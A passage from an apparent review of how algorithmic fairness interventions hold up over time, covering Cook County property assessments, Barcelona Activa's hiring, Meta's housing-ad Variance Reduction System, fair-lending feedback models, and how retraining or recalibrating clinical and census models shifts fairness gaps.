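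The large number of sales makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is, because the county introduced the reform in only three regions. Liu's preferred test is a bootstrap that treats each region as a single unit. It gives p = 0.03 when it accounts for both price and the racial composition of neighbourhoods, and p = 0.08 when it accounts for price alone. Treating the 38 townships as separate units gives p < 0.01 but overstates how much independent evidence there is. Liu also reassigned the reform to each region in turn. The real assignment produced the largest effect, but with only three possible assignments the p-value can't be lower than 0.33.

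Other evidence supports the result. The slope changed abruptly in the quarter of the reassessment, whereas a shift in house prices would have changed it gradually. The new assessor had revalued the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020 without the new model, and those reassessments moved the slope by at most about 0.05. The new model was also more accurate in Chicago, where the average valuation error fell from 40% to 28%.

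The results on race are less certain. Among homes of the same price, the old system gave lower assessments in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, because it relied on coarse neighbourhood averages. The reform weakened that link by about a third, but the change was not statistically significant at the 5% level in the preferred test (p = 0.12), and similar changes occurred at three of the suburban reassessments. Assessing equally priced homes more equally also meant raising assessments in minority neighbourhoods relative to white ones, so whether the change counts as a gain depends on the chosen standard of fairness.

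### How frozen values change who is over-assessed

The county's assessed values stay the same between reassessments while prices move. Suppose a town taxes only two homes, and the assessor overvalues the cheap one and undervalues the expensive one. Before the next reassessment, the cheap home's price grows faster than the expensive one's.

| | At the assessment | Some years later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
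| Cheap home: assessed value | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cheap home: market price | $100,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Cheap home: assessment ratio | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Expensive home: assessed value | $360,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Expensive home: market price | $400,000 | $480,000 | $500,000 |
| Expensive home: assessment ratio | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cheap home's share of the tax | 25% | 25% | 25% |
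| Cheap home's share of the market value | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Price slope | −0.21 | 0 | +0.20 |

At first, the cheap home makes up 20% of the total value, but its owner pays 25% of the tax. Because the cheap home's price grows faster than the expensive home's, the same bill is exactly fair some years later and too low after that, even though the assessor has done nothing. If the expensive home's price had grown faster instead, the original unfairness would have become worse.

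Prices in the southern suburbs followed this pattern, nearly doubling between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rising by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The region's slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 in 2020, while the 2017 values were still in force. The part of the slope that reflects differences between neighbourhoods, rather than within them, changed more, from −0.23 to −0.05 over the same three years, and reached +0.05 by 2022.

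The new model introduced in 2023 had no detectable effect on regressivity. Liu's main estimate is 0.007 (standard error 0.033). In every version of the analysis, the confidence interval ends below 0.08, so an effect close to Chicago's 0.216 is unlikely. For homes sold in 2023, the slope was −0.39 with the old values and −0.43 with the new ones.

One reason is that uneven price growth had already removed the differences between neighbourhoods that the reform could have corrected. A reassessment replaces every home's old value with a new prediction, so how much it improves fairness depends on how unfair the old values had become. In Chicago, the part of the slope that compares neighbourhoods went from −0.12 before the reform to +0.10 after it, an improvement of 0.22. In the southern suburbs, it went from +0.05 to −0.08.

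The starting points account for about half of the difference between those two changes. The other half comes from the new values themselves, and Liu attributes it to the end of the boom. The model valued each neighbourhood at about the level its prices had reached. In 2023, prices in the cheapest southern neighbourhoods rose by 4% and in the most expensive by 6%, after years in which the cheapest had grown much faster. The new values were therefore too high, relative to prices, in the neighbourhoods that had been catching up.

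Suppose the assessor in the two-home town correctly revalues the homes at $200,000 and $500,000. If the cheap home's price then stays flat while the expensive one's rises by 6%, the ratios of assessed value to price become 1.00 and 0.94, and the cheap home is again over-assessed relative to the other. In Chicago, prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising faster after 2021, so the same model under-assessed homes there relative to those elsewhere in the city.

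The 2023 values were no more accurate overall than the ones they replaced, with an average error of 26.7% in both cases, and Liu is less sure why. It is partly because the 2020 reassessment had already cut the error from 35.7%. Liu also built two models from the county's published data, one flexible and one simple. The flexible model did about as well as the simple one while price trends continued, but 0.7 percentage points worse when those trends ended in 2023. These were not the county's models, and Liu presents the result only as a plausible explanation.

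The difference between the two regions is also less certain than the separate estimates suggest. Over matched periods, the Chicago effect exceeds the southern one by 0.238, but the preferred test gives p = 0.11. The northern suburbs don't resolve this uncertainty, because their old assessments were already fairly accurate. The reform reduced the average error there only from 17.1% to 15.9% and had no detectable effect on the slope.

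### Did the gains decay?

The two-year estimate for Chicago ends in 2022, but Liu's data on later sales continue to 2025. The table below tracks each set of values from the year the county set them until the next reassessment. Its slopes come from a simpler calculation than the main estimate, so they differ slightly from the figures above.

| Region and period | New values, first year | Same values, three years later | Replacement values, same sales |
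|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2018–2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 (reform) |
| Chicago, 2021–2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Northern suburbs, 2019–2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 (reform) |
| Northern suburbs, 2022–2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Southern suburbs, 2017–2020 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Southern suburbs, 2020–2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 (reform) |

Chicago's slope improved by 0.19 when the reform took effect, then worsened by 0.06 over the next three years. The later worsening is the closest the study comes to direct evidence of decay, but it is weak evidence. If the estimates for the two years are independent, the change is smaller than its standard error. There is also no comparison to show how the old system would have performed in those later years. Chicago's assessments in 2024 were still much less regressive than in 2018.

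The clearest worsening after the reform was in the northern suburbs, where the slope fell from −0.21 to −0.30, a change of about 2.7 standard errors on the same assumption. This can't be decay, because the reform had produced no detectable improvement there. The next reassessment brought the slope back to −0.19.

The early improvement in the southern suburbs' slope, from −0.46 to −0.38, is also statistically weak, at only about one standard error. The change between neighbourhoods is stronger evidence, at a little over two standard errors. By 2023, after two reassessments and a new model, the region's slope was back to −0.43. Homes there were valued more accurately than in 2017, but the valuations were about as biased against cheaper homes overall.

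Price movements have also changed how fair property taxes are outside Cook County. Liu cites Hodge and colleagues (2017) on Detroit, where assessments became sharply regressive as market values fell faster than assessed values. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that Philadelphia's move to more frequent reassessment made its property tax fairer, though unevenly across neighbourhoods.

### A hiring gap that narrowed by itself

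Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, then read the profiles it returns and choose whom to shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

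The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 to 1.3 percentage points, but the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. That drop explains some of the narrowing but probably not all of it, because halving both groups' rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 points. If the overall rate lies midway between the men's and women's rates, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor using the usual warning level of 0.8 would then have flagged the agency in 2017 and cleared it in 2022.

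The measurements show that the gap drifted, but they can't show why. Galdón-Clavell found no record that anyone retrained the system or tried to make it fairer during those years. She suggests that the number of applicants per vacancy may have grown, which would explain the lower rates but not which candidates gained from the change. Staff didn't record their search terms or why they rejected people, and TalentClue doesn't disclose how it matches and ranks candidates. The data don't include skills or experience, and 24% of the records omit the candidate's gender.

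A change in the mix of jobs could also narrow the gap. Over the whole period, the agency shortlisted 11.9% of men and 9.0% of women for full-time jobs, but 11.7% of men and 12.1% of women for part-time ones. If it had switched from only full-time jobs to an even mix, the gap would have shrunk from 2.9 percentage points to 1.2 without any change in women's chances in either kind of job. The annual figures don't separate full-time from part-time jobs, so nobody can rule this out.

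The result of a fairness check depends as much on the measure as on the date. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. Checking hiring alone would have revealed no problem, even though the agency shortlisted women for mid-salary jobs at 79% of the rate for men.

### A fix under constant adjustment

The housing advertisements are the best example of a fairness intervention that kept working. In June 2022, Meta settled a US government case accusing it of discrimination in how it delivered these ads. Under the settlement, it built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts delivery while an ad is running so that its viewers would resemble the audience eligible to see it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta's paper on the system, describes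 it as a post-processing method and reports that it reduced the disparity in simulations and live experiments.

The settlement defines an ad's "variance" as the share of its views that would have to go to a different group for its actual audience to match its eligible audience. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but account for 42% of the views, the variance for sex is 8%. Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for a set proportion of ads. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for that proportion, which rose in stages during 2023.

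Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results for each four-month period. It published its first check in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and repeated the same measurements in later reports (Guidehouse, October 2023; Guidehouse, 2024). The table gives the share of ads with at least 300 views that were within the 10% limit, with the target in brackets.

| | January–April 2023 | May–August 2023 | May–August 2024 |
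|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 87.6% (80.6%) | 93.5% (84.8%) | 93.7% (90.2%) |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 75.6% (69.7%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 83.8% (80.1%) |

Under a stricter limit of 5%, the share for sex rose from 78.1% to 86.7% and then stayed level at 86.3%, while the share for race rose steadily from 52.1% to 64.0%. On these measures, the intervention didn't become less effective in its first twenty months.

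Meta doesn't know its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas, then adds random noise to protect privacy. When Guidehouse tested the calculation on invented data, the noise cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The published figures may therefore understate how well the system works, but they also depend heavily on technical choices. For real ads, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it checked the arithmetic but not the underlying records. Showing a housing ad to a balanced audience also doesn't guarantee equal access to the home.

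The record also doesn't show how long the benefit would have lasted without further work. Unlike a one-time adjustment to a model, the system keeps correcting the audience of each ad, and Meta had to meet rising targets under a court settlement, with an outside reviewer checking every four months. The reports don't include a group of ads without the system in later periods, so it isn't possible to separate the system's effect from other changes in Meta's advertising.

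Some disparities in advertising fade without any intervention. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) studied search ads that appeared more often after searches for Black names. The algorithm had less data on those names and took longer to learn which ads to show. The disparity faded as the data accumulated. A company that had introduced a fairness fix at the start might have credited the fix with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

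## How a fairness fix changes the people it is applied to

House prices in Cook County changed for reasons unrelated to any fairness fix. But a fairness fix can also change the population it is applied to, because the decisions it produces affect people's later circumstances. For example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. When the borrower applies again, the lender sees a score that its earlier decision to lend helped to set.

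The decision also determines which outcomes the lender records, since only approved applicants can repay or default. Borrowers changed by the decision become the next applicants, and the recorded outcomes become the next training data, so each round of decisions affects the next. Gohar and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, where extra patrols in an area lead to more reported incidents there, which then seem to justify more patrols.

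### When extra lending helps a group

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when a fairness rule benefits the disadvantaged group. Delayed impact is the effect of a decision on people's later circumstances. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same. For someone who repays with probability r, the expected effect of a loan is:

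75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150

This is zero when r is 2/3. Each loan to someone less likely than that to repay pulls the group's expected average score down.

In the lending example, group B has 400 people who repay 90% of the time, 200 who repay 60% of the time and 400 who repay 30% of the time. The table shows how one round of lending changes the group's average score.

| Who in group B gets a loan | Approval rate | Change in average score |
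|---|---|---|
| Top band (the original single cut-off) | 40% | +21.0 |
| Top and middle bands (the equal opportunity fix) | 60% | +18.0 |
| The same, plus 40 people from the lowest band (demographic parity) | 64% | +14.7 |
| The same, but with 218 people from the lowest band | 82% | 0 |
| Everyone | 100% | −15.0 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They distinguish active harm, where the group's average score falls, from relative harm, where it rises less than it would have without the fairness rule. The lender's equal opportunity fix causes relative harm because its 200 extra borrowers repay only 60% of the time. If they repaid 70% of the time, the fix would raise the average by 22.5 points, more than the single cut-off would.

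A fairness rule has more room to help when the lender is very cautious. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when r, the probability of repayment, is 0.8. It turns away people whose r is between 0.67 and 0.8, even though loans would raise their scores on average. A lender that loses ten times as much as it earns breaks even at 0.91 and turns away more such people.

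Liu and colleagues found results that fit this reasoning when they used a sample of 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 to simulate lending to Black and white Americans. At the four-to-one ratio, demographic parity made the bank lend so widely that the Black group's average score fell. The average did not fall under demographic parity at ten to one, or under equal opportunity at either ratio.

Equal opportunity isn't always the safer rule, though. Liu and colleagues found that it could harm the disadvantaged group in some possible populations where demographic parity would help. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to that group if a profit-maximising lender already approves a larger share of its would-be repayers than of the other group's. They also showed that if a lender underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to begin with, so both rules are more likely to help.

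The average score can fall even when most people gain. Of the 200 people in group B's middle band, 120 repay and gain 75 points each, while 80 default and lose 150 each, so the average falls by 15 points. The score also doesn't show what the borrowers did with the money.

### How much depends on the assumed response

Liu and colleagues assume that a rejection does not change a credit score. They accept that it may lower the score slightly in reality, but consider this small compared with the effect of a default. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same kind of model and data, but its main simulations subtract 50 points for a rejection. Changing this assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether a fairness fix helps the people it is applied to.

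The table gives the repayment probability above which a loan leaves a person with a higher expected score than a rejection would, if a default lowers the score by 150 points.

| Points gained by repaying | Rejection costs nothing | Rejection costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 75 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a gain of 75 points and no penalty for rejection, the lender's equal opportunity fix left group B 3 points worse off than the single cut-off did. With the same lender and applicants but the 50-point penalty, the fix helps group B, whose average falls by only 2 points, compared with 9 under the single cut-off.

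Valdrighi and colleagues also asked whether the usual trade-off between profit and fairness still holds once people respond. They calculated 200 lending policies that gave fairness increasing weight, applied one round of lending to 500,000 simulated applicants, and then measured each policy again on the population it had produced. When they defined fairness as a low rejection rate for the worse-off group, every policy that gave it little or no weight had a fairer alternative that left the lender with no greater loss. In the 75-point case, the smallest adjustment with no such alternative lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580.

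The lender gains because lending to a borrower near the break-even point costs it little now. If she repays, she is a more profitable customer next time, and if she defaults, the lender can turn her away. The result changed when Valdrighi and colleagues defined fairness as equal rejection rates. The lender could then also close the gap by rejecting more white applicants, whose cut-off rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88% of the sample, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

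One of their tests also shows that accuracy can be misleading. They assumed that scores never rise and that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. Giving more weight to fairness improved the lender's accuracy, because newly approved Black borrowers defaulted and became less creditworthy, so more of the lender's later rejections were correct.

### Why the loop can look like decay

Applying the old rule to the new scores shows what a fix still achieves only if the fix hasn't affected those scores. Suppose that repaying moves a borrower up one band (or keeps them in the top one), defaulting moves them down one, and rejected applicants stay where they are. After one round, group A's approval rate falls from 64% to 57.6%, because 64 of its borrowers defaulted. Group B's rate depends on the comparison:

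| | Group B's approval rate | Gap to group A |
|---|---|---|
| With the fix | 52% | 5.6 points |
| Old cut-off, applied to the same people | 48% | 9.6 points |
| Old cut-off, if the lender had never used the fix | 36% | 21.6 points |

The fix originally removed 20 points of the gap and now removes 16, because without it group B's rate would be 36%. Applying the old cut-off to the same people suggests that the fix now removes only 4 points. The difference between the two estimates comes from the 120 people in the middle band who repaid their first loan and rose into the top one. A lender that relied on the lower estimate might drop the fix, even though the estimate is low because the fix worked. To avoid that mistake, the lender would need a comparison group that never had the fix, like the Cook County regions still waiting for the new model.

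### Models that learn from their own decisions

The record of outcomes can also undermine a fix. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues tested this in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), using more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large bank. A fraud model blocked suspicious applications, so a false positive was an honest applicant it blocked. As a fairness fix, they set separate cut-offs for older and younger applicants so that both groups had the same false positive rate on the data used for checking.

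Banks can't learn whether a blocked applicant was honest, and they commonly label all blocked applicants as fraudsters when they train the next model. Pombal and colleagues copied this practice over four rounds, and each new model was trained on its predecessors' mistakes as if they were correct labels. The data used to check the models contained the same false labels, so blocking an honest person again counted as a correct detection.

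The bank would have believed it was wrongly blocking 5% of honest applicants, but the actual rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%. Even with the separate cut-offs, the gap between the age groups tended to widen as false labels accumulated. Discarding older training data, another common practice, brought the believed and actual rates closer together but seemed to widen the gap between the groups. These results are fairly direct evidence that a loop can erode a fairness intervention. The applications were real, but the researchers produced the loop themselves by relabelling past cases.

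In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed much longer chains of models to study model-induced distribution shift, their term for changes in data caused by earlier models. In one set of experiments, they trained each image classifier on labels from the one before it. On two sets of digit images, coloured to create artificial groups, accuracy fell by 10–15% over 40 generations and the fairness gaps grew. In one of these image sets, the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds each grew by about 20 points.

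The damage was greater when the images also came from earlier models. In a collection of celebrity faces, the minority gender group eventually disappeared from the generated images. Adding an equal amount of real data slowed the decline considerably. These chains began with models that had no fairness fix, so they show how unfairness can grow rather than how a fix decays. They are also close to a worst case, because each model's artificial data all came from the model just before it.

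Wyllie and colleagues then intervened at every generation by choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label appeared about equally often. In the chains of classifiers, this reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. But on one of the digit sets, the equalized odds gap began to grow after about 15 generations while the demographic parity gap kept shrinking. The fourth dataset, of faces from seven racial groups, didn't improve because the image generator produced too few usable examples of the smaller groups.

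Checking each of these models against its predecessor's labels would not have revealed the problem. By that test, the classifiers were nearly 100% accurate and had no equalized odds gap, because each had learned to reproduce those labels.

### Gaps between groups that differ only at the start

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, asked whether a disparity can last when nothing distinguishes two groups except their starting point. In their model, people decide whether to become qualified for a loan by copying whatever seems to work for others in their own group. If s is the share of a group that is qualified, and W₁ and W₀ are the average success of qualified and unqualified people, the next share is:

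s × W₁ / (s × W₁ + (1 − s) × W₀)

A bank with a single cut-off retrains its model each round to maximise its returns. The cut-off depends only on the overall share of qualified people. Once that share reaches a level at which W₁ equals W₀, nobody gains by switching between being qualified and unqualified, so every group stops changing. If that level is 50%, two equally large groups that are 70% and 30% qualified stay that way indefinitely. The bank satisfies equalized odds the whole time because it treats qualified people alike in both groups, and does the same for unqualified people.

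In simulations, demographic parity didn't close the gap either. The less qualified group received more loans but had less reason to become qualified. This follows from the assumed payoffs, in which an unqualified person with a loan does 5.5 times as well as a qualified person with one.

Two other policies did close the gap. One lets the bank choose the most profitable cut-off for each group separately. The other, feedback control, measures the remaining gap in qualification each round and adjusts the cut-offs in proportion to it. Both are stricter with the less qualified group, so fewer unqualified people in that group get loans. With two groups of equal size, one 30% qualified and the other 70%, feedback control at the strength used in the simulation raises the first group's cut-off by about a tenth of a standard deviation and lowers the second's by the same amount. Raab and Liu note that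 a bank could combine this with a lower cut-off for everyone, so nobody loses a loan they would otherwise have received.

Unlike a one-off fix, feedback control responds to changes in the population. But the case for it assumes that people never copy anyone outside their own group. Raab and Liu call this their weakest assumption and expect that even fairly weak contact between groups would close the gap under the ordinary single cut-off.

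### Working around a fix

People can also shift their discrimination to a step that the fix doesn't cover. To prevent drivers from discriminating, ride-sharing platforms withheld riders' names and photographs until a driver had accepted the request. In *When Transparency Fails*, Mejia and Parker (2021) varied the names and photographs on riders' profiles in a field experiment. Racial discrimination had disappeared from the request stage, but it showed up in cancellations after drivers saw the rider's name and photograph.

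An audit of acceptance rates could miss this. Suppose drivers accept 90% of requests from each of two groups, then cancel 5% of the accepted rides for one group and 15% for the other. About 85.5% of the first group's requests would lead to a ride, compared with 76.5% of the second's. To find the gap, an auditor would have to follow each request to the end of the journey.

Unlike the lending and classifier studies, the experiment observed real people responding to a fix. It shows that discrimination can move to another stage, but not that a fix weakens over time. The people a model is meant to catch can also adapt. When Pombal and colleagues simulated fraudsters in one group who abandoned the habits that used to give them away, the best models, which had no fairness fix, became less accurate and less fair.

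### Judging the path as well as the result

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, argue that researchers focus too much on ideal end states, such as a gap of zero on a fixed dataset. They discuss the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion to judge the procedure itself, because nobody can reliably predict the social consequences of a decision rule. They instead propose judging the whole trajectory by its temporal dynamics, its robustness and how people represent it.

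In the lending models, Raab and Liu's two successful policies lead to the same end state, but they can differ in how long the less qualified group faces a stricter cut-off. The lender's equal opportunity fix isn't robust, because its benefit depends on whether a rejection lowers an applicant's score by 50 points or not at all. The choice of measure matters too, since the same round of loans looks harmful by average score but helpful by the number of people whose scores rise.

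This approach is better than testing on a single date, but it doesn't remove Elster's difficulty. Judging a trajectory in advance requires predicting it, and the predictions come from models that assume how people will respond. According to Gohar and colleagues, studies in this field typically propose a model of how people respond, use it to expose unfairness and then suggest a better policy. If they test the policy only in the same model, its success is weak evidence that it would work in a population that responds differently. Liu and colleagues propose that lenders directly maximise the disadvantaged group's score gains within a limit on lost profit, but they acknowledge that this too requires an accurate model of outcomes.

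Lenders could replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, except that only those above it get the loan. A lender could compare the two groups' credit scores a year or two later to estimate whether a loan helps or harms the people near the cut-off whom its fairness fix brings in.

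## What retraining and updating do to fairness

The owner of a model whose predictions are getting worse has three main ways to update it. Recalibration keeps the model but rescales its scores to match how often the outcome occurs. Retraining fits the model again on newer data. The owner can also add inputs that the old model lacked. These updates usually optimize results across the whole population, which doesn't protect any particular group.

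Owners also often leave models unchanged, at least in medicine. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 2% of the AI medical devices on the US market reported retraining on new data. Judging what an update does to fairness requires comparing the updated model with the same model without the update.

### Why a better model can serve one group worse

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict complications. Group A makes up 90% of its patients and has a true risk of 10%. Group B makes up the other 10% and has a true risk of 8%. The model predicts 8% for everyone, which is right for group B and 2 points too low for group A. The hospital compares the predictions with the outcomes of all its patients, finds an average risk of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 8% = 9.8%, and raises every prediction to 9.8%.

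The table shows the errors in percentage points. The middle column adds a second starting point, where the old model predicted 9%.

| | Old model predicts 8% | Old model predicts 9% | After pooled recalibration (9.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for group A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Error for group B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average error per patient | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Gap between the groups' errors | 2.0 | 0 | 1.6 |

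If the old model predicted 8%, recalibration cuts the average error by four-fifths. The gap between the groups' errors shrinks slightly, but group B, whose predictions used to be exactly right, now has the larger error. If the old model predicted 9%, the average error still falls, but the gap grows from zero to 1.6 percentage points. In both cases, the update counts every patient equally, so group A has nine times as much influence on the new prediction as group B.

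### Ten years of surgical risk models

Davis and colleagues tracked updated and frozen models across 1,739,666 surgical cases at US veterans' hospitals. Using the 172,345 cases from 2013, they built three random forests to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The inputs were based on those of an established American surgical risk calculator and left out race. They applied the models to the cases from 2014 to 2023 and measured performance every quarter.

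One version of each model stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, an automatic alarm detected worsening calibration across all patients, and a statistical test then identified the mildest correction that would help. Every correction was a recalibration, so the underlying forests never changed. Over the ten years, the death model received two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

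All three frozen models became less accurate and less well calibrated. The updates kept calibration stable for death and pneumonia but did not restore overall accuracy. For readmission, they restored both calibration and accuracy. Their effect on the fairness gaps was smaller and much less consistent. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between two groups in how far predicted risks are from observed risks.

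| Gap | Frozen model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable difference from frozen |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was larger than frozen in later years |
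| Readmission: accuracy, Black and white patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and white patients | Widened | Still widened |

The calibration of the pneumonia model resembles the worked example, since men made up 91% of the cases. Drift made the frozen model's calibration worse for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap. Recalibration then improved the predictions for men more than for women, and the gap didn't narrow. Unlike group B in the example, women didn't lose in absolute terms, so it would be odd to prefer the frozen model for its smaller gap.

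The race gap in the same model is more worrying. In 2013 the model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened. Since the gap grew while accuracy fell faster for the group that started ahead, the small advantage for Black patients must have
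 become a larger disadvantage.

Which group the models disadvantaged also depended on the measure. At the start, all three were more accurate for women, by 9 to 12.5 points, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms about women. But two of them did worse for women on equal opportunity, which compares the share of actual cases detected in each group. That share was lower for women than for men by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model, with no clear difference in the death model. The gaps also changed differently over time. In the frozen pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed over the same decade in which the accuracy gap widened.

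The most successful update restored the readmission model's accuracy, but the updated model detected a smaller share of actual readmissions than the model had in 2013. The frozen model's share had risen over the same period.

These models had no fairness fix that could decay, and Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. The study also included too few women for many of the estimates about them to be precise. Davis and colleagues only recalibrated the models, so the study doesn't show what full retraining would have done.

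### What goes into the update

Anyone who fully retrains a model must decide how much old data to keep. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies on records from 496 children and young adults with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of severely high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and tested these strategies: never retraining, or retraining after each batch on all past data, on the latest batch alone, or on a random sample of past data about as large as one batch.

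Retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity between patients grouped by sex, age, or their caregivers' education or income. Retraining on all past data or on the random sample gave smaller and steadier gaps. The random sample was no larger than a batch, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. A likelier reason is that each patient belonged to only one batch. Each dataset had 99 to 181 patients, so a batch held roughly 16 to 30 of them, while the random sample drew on many more. With so few patients, chance could also have produced large gaps. As in the surgical study, the models had no fairness fix that retraining could undo.

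Adding a new input to a model can hurt people who have no data for it. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, tested this on 78,475 emergency department visits. The original model predicted hospital admission from the patient's first assessment and vital signs, and the update added laboratory results for patients who had any within three hours. They assumed staff would review the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

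The update caught more of the patients who went on to be admitted. But among those without laboratory results, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining on the old inputs. At a second hospital, with 100,000 stays, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. The list has a fixed length, so when patients with alarming test results move up, untested patients drop off. When Siddappa and colleagues replaced the laboratory values with random numbers, the loss disappeared, which supports this explanation. The loss occurred in every race, sex and age group they checked, but the share of patients with laboratory results differed by race, so an update like this could also affect a racial gap.

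Whether updating a model narrows a fairness gap can depend on how the analyst counts people. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared updated and frozen models that predicted employment, using the same census records from 29 US states. They measured the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people. When every record counted equally, regular updating reduced the average gap by 0.69 points. When each record counted for the number of people it represents, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points under the first method, even though the gap narrowed, and by 1.06 points under the second.

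Small samples can also hide the harm an update does. A frozen model with no real gap will still show one in most samples, because chance makes the groups' rates differ and the size of a gap can't be negative. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, with 500 relevant cases in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, an update that widens the gap by 5 points appears, on average, to widen it by 3. Repeating the comparison over ten periods makes the estimate more precise, but its average is still 3 points.

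### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Retraining can change a fairness gap even if the population stays the same. Most training procedures involve chance, for example in how they split the data or the order in which they process it. The same procedure can therefore produce many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

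The lender from the earlier examples approves people in group B who score at least 0.6. Suppose it retrains its model, and the new model scores 50 of the 200 people in group B's middle band just below that cut-off. Of these 50, 30 would have repaid and 20 defaulted. Rejecting them adds a net 10 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, which lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. But group B's approval rate falls from 60% to 55%, and the share of its repayers who get a loan falls from 80% to 75%, so equal opportunity no longer holds.

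For people near a cut-off, approval and rejection are almost equally likely to be the right decision, so good models can easily produce different decisions for them. Simulations in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) are consistent with this. Retrained models had almost identical overall performance, and their predictions varied most for people of intermediate risk.

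In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues measured the variation by training about four million models on income, employment and mortgage data. They used samples of 3,000 records and compared the selection rates of white people with those of everyone else. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 points between the fairest and least fair models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points.

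They also trained models with Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that can limit the gap during training. The limit reduced the average gap in seven of nine combinations of dataset and model type, but the gap varied more from one model to the next in all nine. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the average gap fell from 30.0 to 24.1 points, while its standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.8. A model's owner who retrains it with the same fairness method can therefore get a noticeably different gap each time.

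The 20-point limit and the size of the datasets restrict how far this result extends. Most of the unconstrained models already met that limit on average, and a tighter one might give steadier results. Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger datasets that lenders use.

Multiplicity can also help an owner, who can train many models and keep the fairest of those that are accurate enough. US discrimination law may even require such a search. In these tests, each extra model beyond about 60 brought a gain of only hundredths of a point. But if the next scheduled retraining produces just one model, the owner loses the advantage of having picked the fairest, because the new model's expected gap is the average across all the models that might have resulted. To keep the advantage, the owner would have to repeat the search at every update, perhaps with the sampling methods in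 *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025).

Individuals' scores can also change a lot while the gap between groups stays steady. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) reports that models with a fairness correction gave less consistent scores across retrainings than uncorrected ones. With random forests, the standard deviation of some people's scores reached 0.5, the highest possible for a score between 0 and 1. About half the models must have scored each of these people near 0 and the other half near 1.

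### What happens to a debiased language model

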